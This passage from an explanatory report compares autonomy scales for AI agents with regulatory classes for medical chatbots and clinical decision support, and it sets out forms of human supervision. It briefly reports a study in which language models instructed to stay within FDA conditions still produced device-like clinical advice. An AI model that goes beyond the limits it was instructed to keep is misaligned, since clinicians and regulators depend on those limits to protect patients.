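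This differs from J3016, under which manufacturers assign the level and no test can establish it conclusively. The test Feng and colleagues suggest shows why certification could be difficult. Evaluators first run the agent without help and rate it L5 if it reaches a target success rate. If it falls short, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reaches the target.

An agent's level depends on its skill as well as its design. Suppose two agents both send prescriptions without asking anyone. The accurate one reaches the target without help and gets L5, while the inaccurate one needs help and gets a lower level, even though nobody supervises it in use either.

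In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, and scored what each application could do and how people could oversee it. Three raters agreed fairly well overall (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on the actions an application could take (0.30). Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, the score for agents that never consult the user. Cihon and colleagues list fallback among the things that distinguish the driving levels, but do not score it because it depends partly on how people deploy the agent.

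Evaluators can also look at what happens in use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a scale developed by Shao and colleagues that runs from the AI handling a task alone to a person being involved continuously. Evaluators can use this approach to classify a conversation without knowing what the developer intended, which J3016 does not allow for cars.

### Two scales that follow the driving levels

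Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE levels directly. They use "principal" to mean the person, group or, sometimes, other AI system that directs the agent. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, also cite the driving levels as a model, but describe more loosely how a person and an AI system relate.

| Number | Driving automation | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Morris and colleagues |
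|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person drives | System acts only as the principal dictates | No AI |
| 1 | System controls steering or speed | System does one task, and the principal directly oversees the others | AI as a tool for minor sub-tasks |
| 2 | System controls both, and the person supervises | System does several tasks, and the principal stays ready to take control | AI as a consultant, when a person calls on it |
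| 3 | System drives until it asks the person to take over | System does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | AI as an equal collaborator |
| 4 | System drives and performs the fallback in a limited domain | System does all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others | AI as an expert that leads, with human guidance |
| 5 | Same as Level 4, but in an unlimited domain | System does all tasks without oversight | AI as a fully autonomous agent |

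The "certain circumstances" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's fourth level, A.4, are a version of the operating domain. However, a Level 4 car must handle the fallback itself by reaching a safe stop, while an A.4 agent depends on its principal when circumstances change. An insomnia chatbot at A.4 could run ordinary sessions and hand over a patient who mentions suicide to a therapist. Under the driving definition, a Level 4 chatbot would have to bring that patient to safety without relying on the therapist.

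Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 also differs from the driving standard's Level 3, at which a car makes all the driving decisions until it requests a handover. An A.3 agent relies on its principal for critical decisions even when nothing has gone wrong. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, reliably aligned with people's aims and limited in what it can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate agents on three other dimensions: efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and the range of work they can do. Efficacy is the most relevant to advice. It depends on how much of an effect an agent can have and on whether it acts in a simulation, in the physical world, or only through people. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2 on a scale from E.0 to E.5 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. Their method therefore accounts for the influence of the chatbots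 in Examples D and E, which J3016 would leave at Level 0.

Morris and colleagues connect autonomy to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They grade performance on five levels: "emerging" (comparable to an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile of skilled adults), "exceptional" (the 99th percentile) and "superhuman". In their view, greater capability makes more autonomy possible. They expect, for instance, that AI can work as a consultant once general systems reach the emerging level, but that full autonomy will probably need exceptional or superhuman systems.

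People do not have to use a level once it is unlocked. Even when fully automated cars are widely available, people may want to drive themselves for pleasure, to learn, to take a driving test, or because the sensors have failed. Morris and colleagues therefore agree with Feng and colleagues that people should choose the level. But Feng and colleagues tie high levels less closely to capability, since they would let a weak agent work alone on a simple task.

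The 2023 table listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. But the AI Agent Index (2025), which documents 30 prominent agents, reports that browser agents operate with limited intervention and places them at Level 4 or 5. It places chat agents at Levels 1 to 3. Google DeepMind's follow-up to the AGI levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), focuses on capability and proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities a general system should match.

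Morris and colleagues do not include an operating domain or a fallback in their definitions, although they suggest using different levels in different circumstances. They expect even a fully autonomous agent to know when to consult people, whereas a Level 5 car never depends on a person to take over. Their level names can also cause confusion, because "consultant" refers to the AI at their Level 2 but to the user at Feng and colleagues' L3.

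### Grading by accountability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a method that ExxonMobil developed for its own AI systems. It grades allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept:

- A1, "hands on": a person calls the agent for a single, limited task.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
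- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, must be reversible, or must come with safeguards that limit the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set the goals and limits but do not approve individual steps.
- A5, "mind off": the organisation sets policies, and the agent makes decisions within them.

Reviewers first grade what the agent can do, from C1 to C5. The grade sets a ceiling on the agent's autonomy, and reviewers choose a lower level if the risk at the ceiling is unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, developers must redesign the system.

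One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can plan and complete the whole job, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a badly judged repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but the company only allows it to advise, at A2, because equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is down a well.

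Utah's prescription chatbot would be at A3 while doctors approve every renewal and at A4 once routine renewals go straight to the pharmacy. The method has no separate operating domain, but people set limits in advance at A4 and A5. At A4 they also remain available for exceptions, which makes A4 closer to the driving standard's Level 3 than to its Level 4. The method does not define a safe stop.

Zheng and colleagues developed the method for a company whose own operations suffer if an agent fails. When a chatbot advises the public, the company decides how much accountability to accept, but a patient or tenant bears much of the harm from bad advice. A company willing to take more risks could therefore justify a higher autonomy level for the same chatbot.

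### Use in risk frameworks

Other frameworks already draw on Feng and colleagues' scale. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts their levels for regulated settings and adds five levels of agency, based on what the system can do. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. For example, requiring a doctor's approval may prevent a wrong prescription, but it doesn't make one easier to undo after the patient has taken the tablets.

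*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates autonomy levels L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. It combines the level with scores on twelve aspects of risk, such as how many people a failure could affect. A system is automatically placed in the high-risk tier if it is at L5 or has the highest score on any of the twelve aspects. L3 and L4 affect the tier only when a system is on the border between low and medium risk.

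Access to regulated data gets the highest score. A health chatbot that reads patients' records would therefore probably be high risk at every autonomy level.

### Legal reasoning

*An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) is the most direct adaptation of J3016 to legal advice. Eliot calls J3016 a "gold standard" and hopes that similar levels will help lawyers compare products and expose exaggerated claims by vendors.

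| Level | Name | Examples or scope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Work on paper |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing and online legal documents |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language and predictions about cases |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based or machine-learning systems for legal reasoning |
| 4 | Domain autonomous | Independent legal reasoning within a limited field |
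| 5 | Fully autonomous | Independent reasoning in all fields of law |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability |

Eliot keeps SAE's ban on fractional levels and defines the operating domain as a field of law, such as immigration or bankruptcy, or a type of legal work, such as drafting contracts. He recognises that a field can be so narrow that autonomy within it means little. A vendor might claim Level 4 for real-estate law, for eviction notices, or for one kind of notice in one city.

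The first three levels above zero depend mostly on the type of software, rather than on how the work is divided between lawyer and machine, as it would be in J3016. Eliot uses these levels although he argues elsewhere in the paper that a good scale should not depend on particular techniques, because these keep changing. He admits that the boundaries are unclear and suggests a "reasonableness test" until someone finds a better method. He also expects legal reasoning at Level 4 to match a trained person's, so that level depends on performance as well as independence.

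The tenant's chatbot in Example E is at Level 3 if it only helps with legal reasoning, and at Level 4 if it can reason without help about eviction as well as a lawyer. In 2020 Eliot knew of no system at Level 4 or above.

None of Eliot's levels specifies a fallback. Suppose the chatbot is reliable on eviction law, but the tenant mentions having filed for bankruptcy. Under his scheme, the bankruptcy could take the case outside the chatbot's field, but the levels do not require the chatbot to notice this, find a lawyer or warn the tenant that the deadline still applies.

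### Financial advice

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars. They use the example to explain efficacy and do not propose separate levels for financial advice.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a more detailed scoring system for agents, with examples from trading and credit. The system rates potential harm from 1 to 10. Looking up information scores 1, making recommendations to a person with authority over an important decision scores 5, and having direct access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10. The manager of the business line sets the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it.

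A second score measures autonomy from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, the agent acts after a set time unless someone intervenes, much like step 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At 3, people review summaries of its actions daily. At 4, they see only the exceptions, and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

These scores are more useful to a bank deciding how closely to watch its own agents than to a customer asking for advice. Suppose a chatbot recommends that a customer move their pension into a risky fund, and the customer does so. This fits the lowest autonomy score because the customer approved the action, but they may not have understood the risk.

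### When the user is a patient or tenant

In Example C, the patient requests the renewal, so the patient is the user by Feng and colleagues' definition. At L1, the patient would decide which drug interactions to check. At L3, the agent could usefully ask the patient about side effects, but the patient probably couldn't say whether a potassium result matters. At L4, the patient would approve their own prescription.

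If the user is a patient, reducing the agent's autonomy would give more of the medical judgement to someone without medical training. ARC's rule that L1 and L2 are low risk makes sense if the user is a doctor, but for a patient these lower levels could be more dangerous than the higher ones.

The doctor's role is also hard to represent. Utah's doctors check every renewal, but they are neither the people making the request nor the agent. If they stopped checking, the patient's role would stay the same, and so would the level. Treating the clinic as the user would solve that problem, but the level would no longer describe what the patient does.

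Kasirzadeh and Gabriel run into a similar difficulty with ChatGPT-3.5, which they place at A.2 partly because it needs a person to verify its outputs. A cardiologist might be able to verify an answer about chest pain, but most people at home could not.

J3016 requires the user to be qualified even at Level 3, but the scales for AI agents mostly keep the human role without requiring the person to be qualified. An older scale for medical robots, which Eliot reproduces, is an exception because its Level 4 requires supervision by a "qualified doctor". ExxonMobil's oil-field assistant also relies on trained engineers to catch its mistakes.

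Some of the researchers recognise the problem. Feng and colleagues say that an L3 agent should know what expertise its user can contribute. Cihon and colleagues say that understanding users' needs and competence would improve their assessment, but they cannot get that understanding from code.

Users may not know their role, either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what they were supposed to do when working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

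A tenant's chatbot could ask for approval before sending a reply to the landlord. The tenant could check the address and the rent owed, but might not know whether the legal defence in the reply exists.

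## How regulators and payers classify clinical decision support

The autonomy scales that researchers have proposed for chatbots are voluntary, but regulators' classes for medical software affect whether a company may sell a product, what evidence it has to provide first and who checks that evidence. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians, and in some definitions patients, information or recommendations for a care decision. Only some of it counts as a medical device, so these classes don't apply to all of it.

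### The US exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption, which covers software that meets four conditions:

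- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns of measurements from sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It enables those professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

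Decision support that fails any of the four exemption criteria is a device. The criteria apply to each function separately, much as SAE assigns levels to features, so one product can combine exempt and regulated functions.

The type of input can determine how a chatbot is classified. A chatbot that discusses a typed description of a mole uses medical information. If it examines a phone photo of the mole, it is analysing a medical image, because the FDA's definition covers any image that software analyses for a medical purpose. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern.

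Whether the FDA regulates software as a device also depends on its output. Software may offer a professional a list of options, ranked or not, but the FDA does not regard a specific diagnosis or instruction as a recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA softened this rule by saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

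The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support on 6 January and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had accused the agency of adding restrictions not in the statute. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the FDA's January changes, which also covered wellness products, as a significant shift.

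### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The independent-review condition is the part of the exemption closest to a rule about supervision. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the inputs it needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends starting with the details that matter most to the decision.

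Two of the agency's examples show that similar programs can be classified differently. Both search a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it also provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device. The two would rank the same on an autonomy scale, since each makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the doctor.

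A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model may not know enough about the model to explain it in this way. The FDA has raised the possibility of letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information that the agency could use when reviewing other companies' devices. That could help the agency, but it would not help doctors judge a recommendation, because they could not see the files.

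Urgency can also remove the exemption. The FDA considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional has to decide, because automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong) increases when there is no time to think. In 2022 the agency also treated urgency as a reason an output might not count as a recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the agency has dropped that interpretation but still considers urgency when judging independent review.

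The FDA therefore treats similar software differently depending on the patient. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it does intend to enforce them for software that suggests one after an accident, when the patient may need immediate treatment. Similarly, the diagnosis adviser in Example A could be exempt when used for a patient who has been tired for months but would probably be a device when used for suspected heart attacks, even though the doctor decides in both cases.

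The condition depends on what the software enables, not on whether a particular doctor reviews anything. If a doctor accepts every suggestion unread, the software's legal status doesn't change, just as a Level 3 car stays at Level 3 when its driver falls asleep. Liu and Liu's A2 tier is stricter on this point because it requires informed authorisation in each case.

### Software for patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify for the exemption, because its users are not health professionals. The FDA gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. Some low-risk products for patients fall under other policies, including some under which the agency does not enforce the device rules.

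This rule separates the diagnosis adviser, whose user has the training to check its advice, from the home chatbot, although most of the autonomy scales place them together.

However, the home chatbot in Example D is a general-purpose product, and its maker may say that it is not for medical use. Device law depends heavily on intended use, which regulators infer largely from what a company says about its product. But a language model's output may not match the company's stated intention. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's conditions, but the models readily produced device-like decision support across a range of scenarios.

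### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It is the closest the agency has come to an autonomy scale. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

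The paper places software on two axes. The first measures how independently the software acts, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four steps along it:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- information that directs action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
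- fully autonomous action

The second axis measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice can rank low, such as putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, or high, such as whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Among fully autonomous systems, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

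The first axis separates kinds of advice that the driving levels would all place at Level 0. The FDA distinguishes advice that informs from advice that tells someone what to do, and adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency sees a continuum between the two, and that a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Its position on the axis could therefore change from one message to the next.

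The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on either. It also warns that the grid could become an unofficial device class, with sharp jumps in requirements that encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. The existing exemption already has this problem, because a function either meets all four conditions or becomes a device.

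The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. That distinction is fair, but the two tools differ in how directive and urgent their advice is. A patient would still be less able than a doctor to spot a mistake in the same urgent advice.

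US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the two axes relate to these classes, or what testing it would expect in each part of the grid.

Neither axis includes an operating domain or a fallback, but both ideas appear among the abilities that the FDA suggests testing. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten groups of tests. One covers whether the software stays within its intended scope, including during long conversations, and another covers how quickly it recognises danger and refers the patient to a person. Refusing too much or sending too many people to hospital would count as a failure.

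There is little regulatory precedent for generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a narrow language-model function that works under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ over what counts as using generative AI, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, where the language model talks to the patient but does not choose the treatment.

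### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, gives severity even more weight. Its *Software as a Medical Device: Possible Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Considerations* (2014) categorizes software by the purpose of its output and the seriousness of the patient's condition. The categories run from I, with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, with the greatest.

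| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

An output that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. One that drives care helps guide the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. One that informs care sets out options or gathers information without leading to action soon. A condition is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to prevent death or lasting disability.

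Because the matrix combines two questions, very different systems can share a category. Category II includes both software that treats a mild rash without anyone's involvement and software that only provides background information to a specialist treating a stroke.

The matrix also partly accounts for who uses the software. If a layperson uses it for a serious condition without professional support, the IMDRF treats the condition as critical. If a regulator considered a patient's insomnia serious, the chatbot in Example B would be in Category III with a therapist's support and in Category IV without it. This is one of the few places where an official class depends on whether a professional is involved.

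The matrix has no legal force of its own. The FDA refers readers to it for guidance on risk but does not use it to assign US device classes. Sheppard Mullin reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its own guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Three weeks later, however, the agency's decision-support guidance still listed the IMDRF version among existing policies.

### Europe's classes and the duty of oversight

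The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has no exemption like the American one. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and other medical software is in Class I.

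A literal reading of the rule could put much decision support in Class III, since a wrong decision can kill a patient in many areas of medicine. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group therefore relates the classes to the IMDRF matrix. For critical conditions, software that treats or diagnoses is in Class III, software that drives care is in IIb and software that informs care is in IIa. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including Rule 11, that would allow more software into lower classes.

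The class determines who checks the product. A company can generally declare for itself that Class I software meets the rules. Software in Class IIa or higher needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if it needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, which is the nearest official counterpart to a safe stop. But the Act does not define a safe state for a conversation, and it relies on a person to notice that the system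 should stop.

The 2024 text applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, the oversight duty does not yet apply to medical chatbots as of December 2026.

The duty depends on a product's risk class, regardless of how independently the product acts. A chatbot that only retrieves guidelines for doctors can be subject to it, even though a doctor makes every decision. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about chest pain can fall outside it if its maker intends no medical use and no other part of the Act makes it high-risk.

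### Payment codes and a research classification

Payers need to know what work a doctor has done, because that is partly what they are paying for. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, and since 2022 an appendix to the code set has sorted services that use AI by the machine's contribution:

- Assistive: the machine detects relevant data, such as a suspicious spot on a scan, without analysing it or drawing conclusions.
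- Augmentative: the machine analyses or measures the data to produce something clinically meaningful, and a physician or other qualified professional interprets it.
- Autonomous: the machine interprets the data and reaches its own conclusions without a professional's involvement at the time.

The AMA divides autonomous services into three levels. At Level I, the machine offers diagnosis or treatment options, which a professional can contest and must put into effect. At Level II, the machine initiates these options but alerts a professional, who can override it. At Level III, the machine initiates the options, and a professional must take the initiative to contest the decision. These levels resemble the suggestion and veto steps on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale.

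These classes do not depend on how serious the condition is, so a Level III service could concern an ear infection or a stroke. They also do not guarantee payment. A code gives doctors and insurers a common name for a service, but each insurer decides whether to pay for it.

David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University developed another classification in 2021 by studying AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* describes their three levels:

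- With an assistive device, the machine and the clinician do overlapping work. In breast screening, for example, both look for possible cancers, and the clinician decides which ones to follow up.
- With autonomous information, they make separate contributions. A heart monitor might measure the rhythm, and the clinician uses the measurement to reach a diagnosis.
- With an autonomous decision, the device makes a clinical decision, which the device or a clinician can carry out.

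Their example of an autonomous decision is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A general practitioner can refer patients to a specialist based on its findings without interpreting the photographs. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* also places IDx-DR at full automation.

Lyell compares medical AI to cars that companies promote as self-driving even though drivers have to watch the road constantly. He concludes that responsibility for decisions should always remain with the clinician. That conclusion suits assistive devices, where the clinician also looks at the scan the device analyzes, but it is harder to defend for IDx-DR, because a general practitioner who cannot read retinal photographs has no practical way to catch its errors.

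### Classifying the example systems

The table applies the schemes to Examples A to D. It assumes that the prescription chatbot renews tablets for high blood pressure, and that the home chatbot's maker markets it for assessing chest pain. The placements are approximate because a regulator would want to see the maker's claims in detail.

| Example | FDA's current rules | IMDRF | EU Rule 11 | AMA | Lyell and colleagues |
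|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diagnosis adviser | Possibly exempt, but a device for suspected heart attacks | I to III | IIa or IIb | Augmentative | Assistive |
| B, insomnia therapy with a therapist watching | Device | II or III | IIa or IIb | No clear fit | Autonomous decision |
| C, prescription renewal as designed | Probably a device | III | IIb | Autonomous, Level III | Autonomous decision |
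| D, chest pain at home | Device | III or IV | IIb or III | None, as nobody bills for it | No clear fit, as no clinician takes part |

Without the marketing claim, the home chatbot could be outside all of these schemes while giving exactly the same answers.

The prescription and home chatbots show how severity affects classification. Liu and Liu's scale places the prescription chatbot two tiers above the home chatbot, but the IMDRF and the EU would put the home chatbot in the same class or a higher one, because a mistake about chest pain can be fatal within hours.

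The AMA's classes are closer to an autonomy scale. The prescription chatbot fits Level I while Utah's doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and Level III once routine renewals go through without that check. Its IMDRF category and EU class could stay the same, because the drug and the condition have not changed.

The insomnia chatbot is hard to classify under the AMA's definitions. It delivers the treatment itself, which seems autonomous, but a therapist is involved throughout. The definitions mostly cover interpreting data, and a therapy session does not divide neatly into a machine's analysis and a therapist's report.

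### How official classes differ from autonomy scales

The next table sets the official schemes and Lyell's levels beside the driving levels and three of the autonomy scales.

| Scheme | What it grades | Does severity count? | Does it define a fallback? | Who assigns the class | What legally follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's four conditions | Inputs, type of output, user, and whether the user can review its basis | Indirectly, through urgency | No | Maker, though the FDA may disagree | Exemption or regulation as a device |
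| FDA's proposed axes | Independence, and harm from a wrong output | Yes | No, but tests would cover referral to a person | Not settled | Nothing yet |
| IMDRF matrix | Purpose of the output, and seriousness of the condition | Yes | No | Maker or regulator | Nothing by itself |
| EU Rule 11 | Decisions that use the output, and the harm they could cause | Yes | No | Maker, with outside assessment from Class IIa | Type of assessment before sale, and often high-risk status under the AI Act |
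| AMA classes | Work of the machine and of the professional | No | No, only chances to override or contest | AMA's coding panel | A billing category, but no right to payment |
| Lyell and colleagues | How a device and a clinician share a task | No | No | Researchers | Nothing |
| Driving levels | Who drives and who performs the fallback | No | Yes | Manufacturer | Nothing by itself, but some governments attach rules |
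| Stade and colleagues | How much of therapy the AI delivers, and with what oversight | No | Partly, as a therapist may take over | Whoever applies the scale | Nothing |
| Feng and colleagues | Role of the user | No | Partly, as an agent may ask for help | Developer, or an outside certifier under their proposal | Nothing |
| Liu and Liu | Who authorises and carries out an action | No | Partly, as controls may suspend the action | Whoever assesses the system in its workflow | Nothing |

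Official classes depend mostly on intended use, severity and whether a professional can review the output, while autonomy scales are based on who decides or acts. A system can therefore rank low on one kind of scheme and high on the other.

Prof Valmed has low autonomy but is in a raised risk class. It answers clinicians' questions by searching a curated database of guidelines and published research, and a version of ChatGPT writes the answers. The clinician makes the decision and carries it out, so the tool would be at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale and Level 0 on SAE's. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, in 2025 it became the first language model approved in Europe as a Class IIb device.

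The reverse case is software that books hospital appointments, moves them when a clinic overruns and tells patients about the change, all without asking anyone. It would be at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, but US law does not treat it as a medical device because the Cures Act also exempts administrative support for health care facilities.

These placements make sense for their purposes. A regulator deciding how much evidence to require has good reason to worry more about bad stroke advice than about a misplaced appointment. But a hospital planning its night staffing needs to know which systems act without approval, which the risk class does not show.

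A high class also does not guarantee strong evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 8% of the clinical investigations were prospective (planned before researchers collected the data), and 2% were randomised trials.

The two approaches are similar in some places. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* treats software that drafts text for a doctor to sign as assistive documentation, but once the software proposes orders that are ready to carry out, it looks like a medical device. Liu and Liu draw almost the same boundary between A1 and A2.

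European data protection law goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* accordingly distinguishes AI that makes suggestions to a professional, systems that take the medical decision but ask for human input in certain cases, and full automation. The right depends on whether a person really takes part in the decision.

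Liability could depend on autonomy too. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) explains that under US malpractice law, doctors may be to blame both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Some legal scholars propose tying liability to a system's degree of autonomy, but that requires a clear line between assistive and autonomous systems, and people in the field disagree about where it lies. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers are asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

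## What supervision each tier requires

Someone has to be able to catch a chatbot's mistakes, whoever is liable for them. Under J3016, a Level 2 driver watches the road and is ready to correct the system at any moment, a Level 3 fallback-ready user waits for a handover request, and a dispatcher puts a driverless vehicle into service without driving it. The corresponding jobs for a chatbot are watching it live, responding when called, and monitoring overall results.

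Chatbots allow two more forms of supervision because conversations are slower than traffic and leave a written record. A prescription can wait until a doctor approves it, and someone can read a transcript the next day.

| Form | Who supervises | What they must see | How fast they must respond | What they may stop | Tiers it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Professional qualified to make the decision | The output, the facts behind it and any gaps in them | Before the patient needs the answer | The output, before it takes effect | Liu and Liu's A2, Ye and colleagues' L3 |
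| Live watching | Professional following the conversation | Every message as it appears | Seconds | The next message or the whole session | Festor and colleagues' Level 2 |
| On-call response | Professional on duty | The reason for the request and the conversation so far | Minutes in a crisis, perhaps a day for a routine renewal | Whatever the chatbot has put on hold | Festor and colleagues' Level 3, Liu and Liu's A3 |
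| Later review, full or sampled | Professional, ideally independent of the developer | The transcript, the action and what happened to the patient | Before the harm is hard to undo | Repeats of the error, and sometimes its effects | Liu and Liu's A3, with someone on call |
| Monitoring of overall results | Operator or regulator | Rates of harm, complaints and handovers | Days or weeks | The whole service | Festor and colleagues' Level 4, Liu and Liu's A4 |

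Most services would need to combine these forms of supervision. Later review cannot help a patient who is suicidal tonight, so a service that relies on it also needs someone on call.

The tier alone does not always determine which form of supervision applies. The diagnosis adviser and the home chatbot are both in Liu and Liu's tier A1, but only the adviser has a doctor who approves or rejects each suggestion. The home user's only protection may be the company's monitoring of overall results.

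A draft Utah law would use advance approval to divide clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The state's AI policy office posted the draft on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act before any provider has looked at the case if it follows an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review" by a clinician.

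Review is meaningful, under the draft, if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five arrangements:

- spot checks on a fraction of the outputs
- review that comes only once the patient has the output
- a purely technical check, for example that the software worked or that no field is blank
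- a default under which the output goes out if no clinician blocks it
- sign-off by a clinician whose workload, schedule or access to information rules out a real judgement of the case

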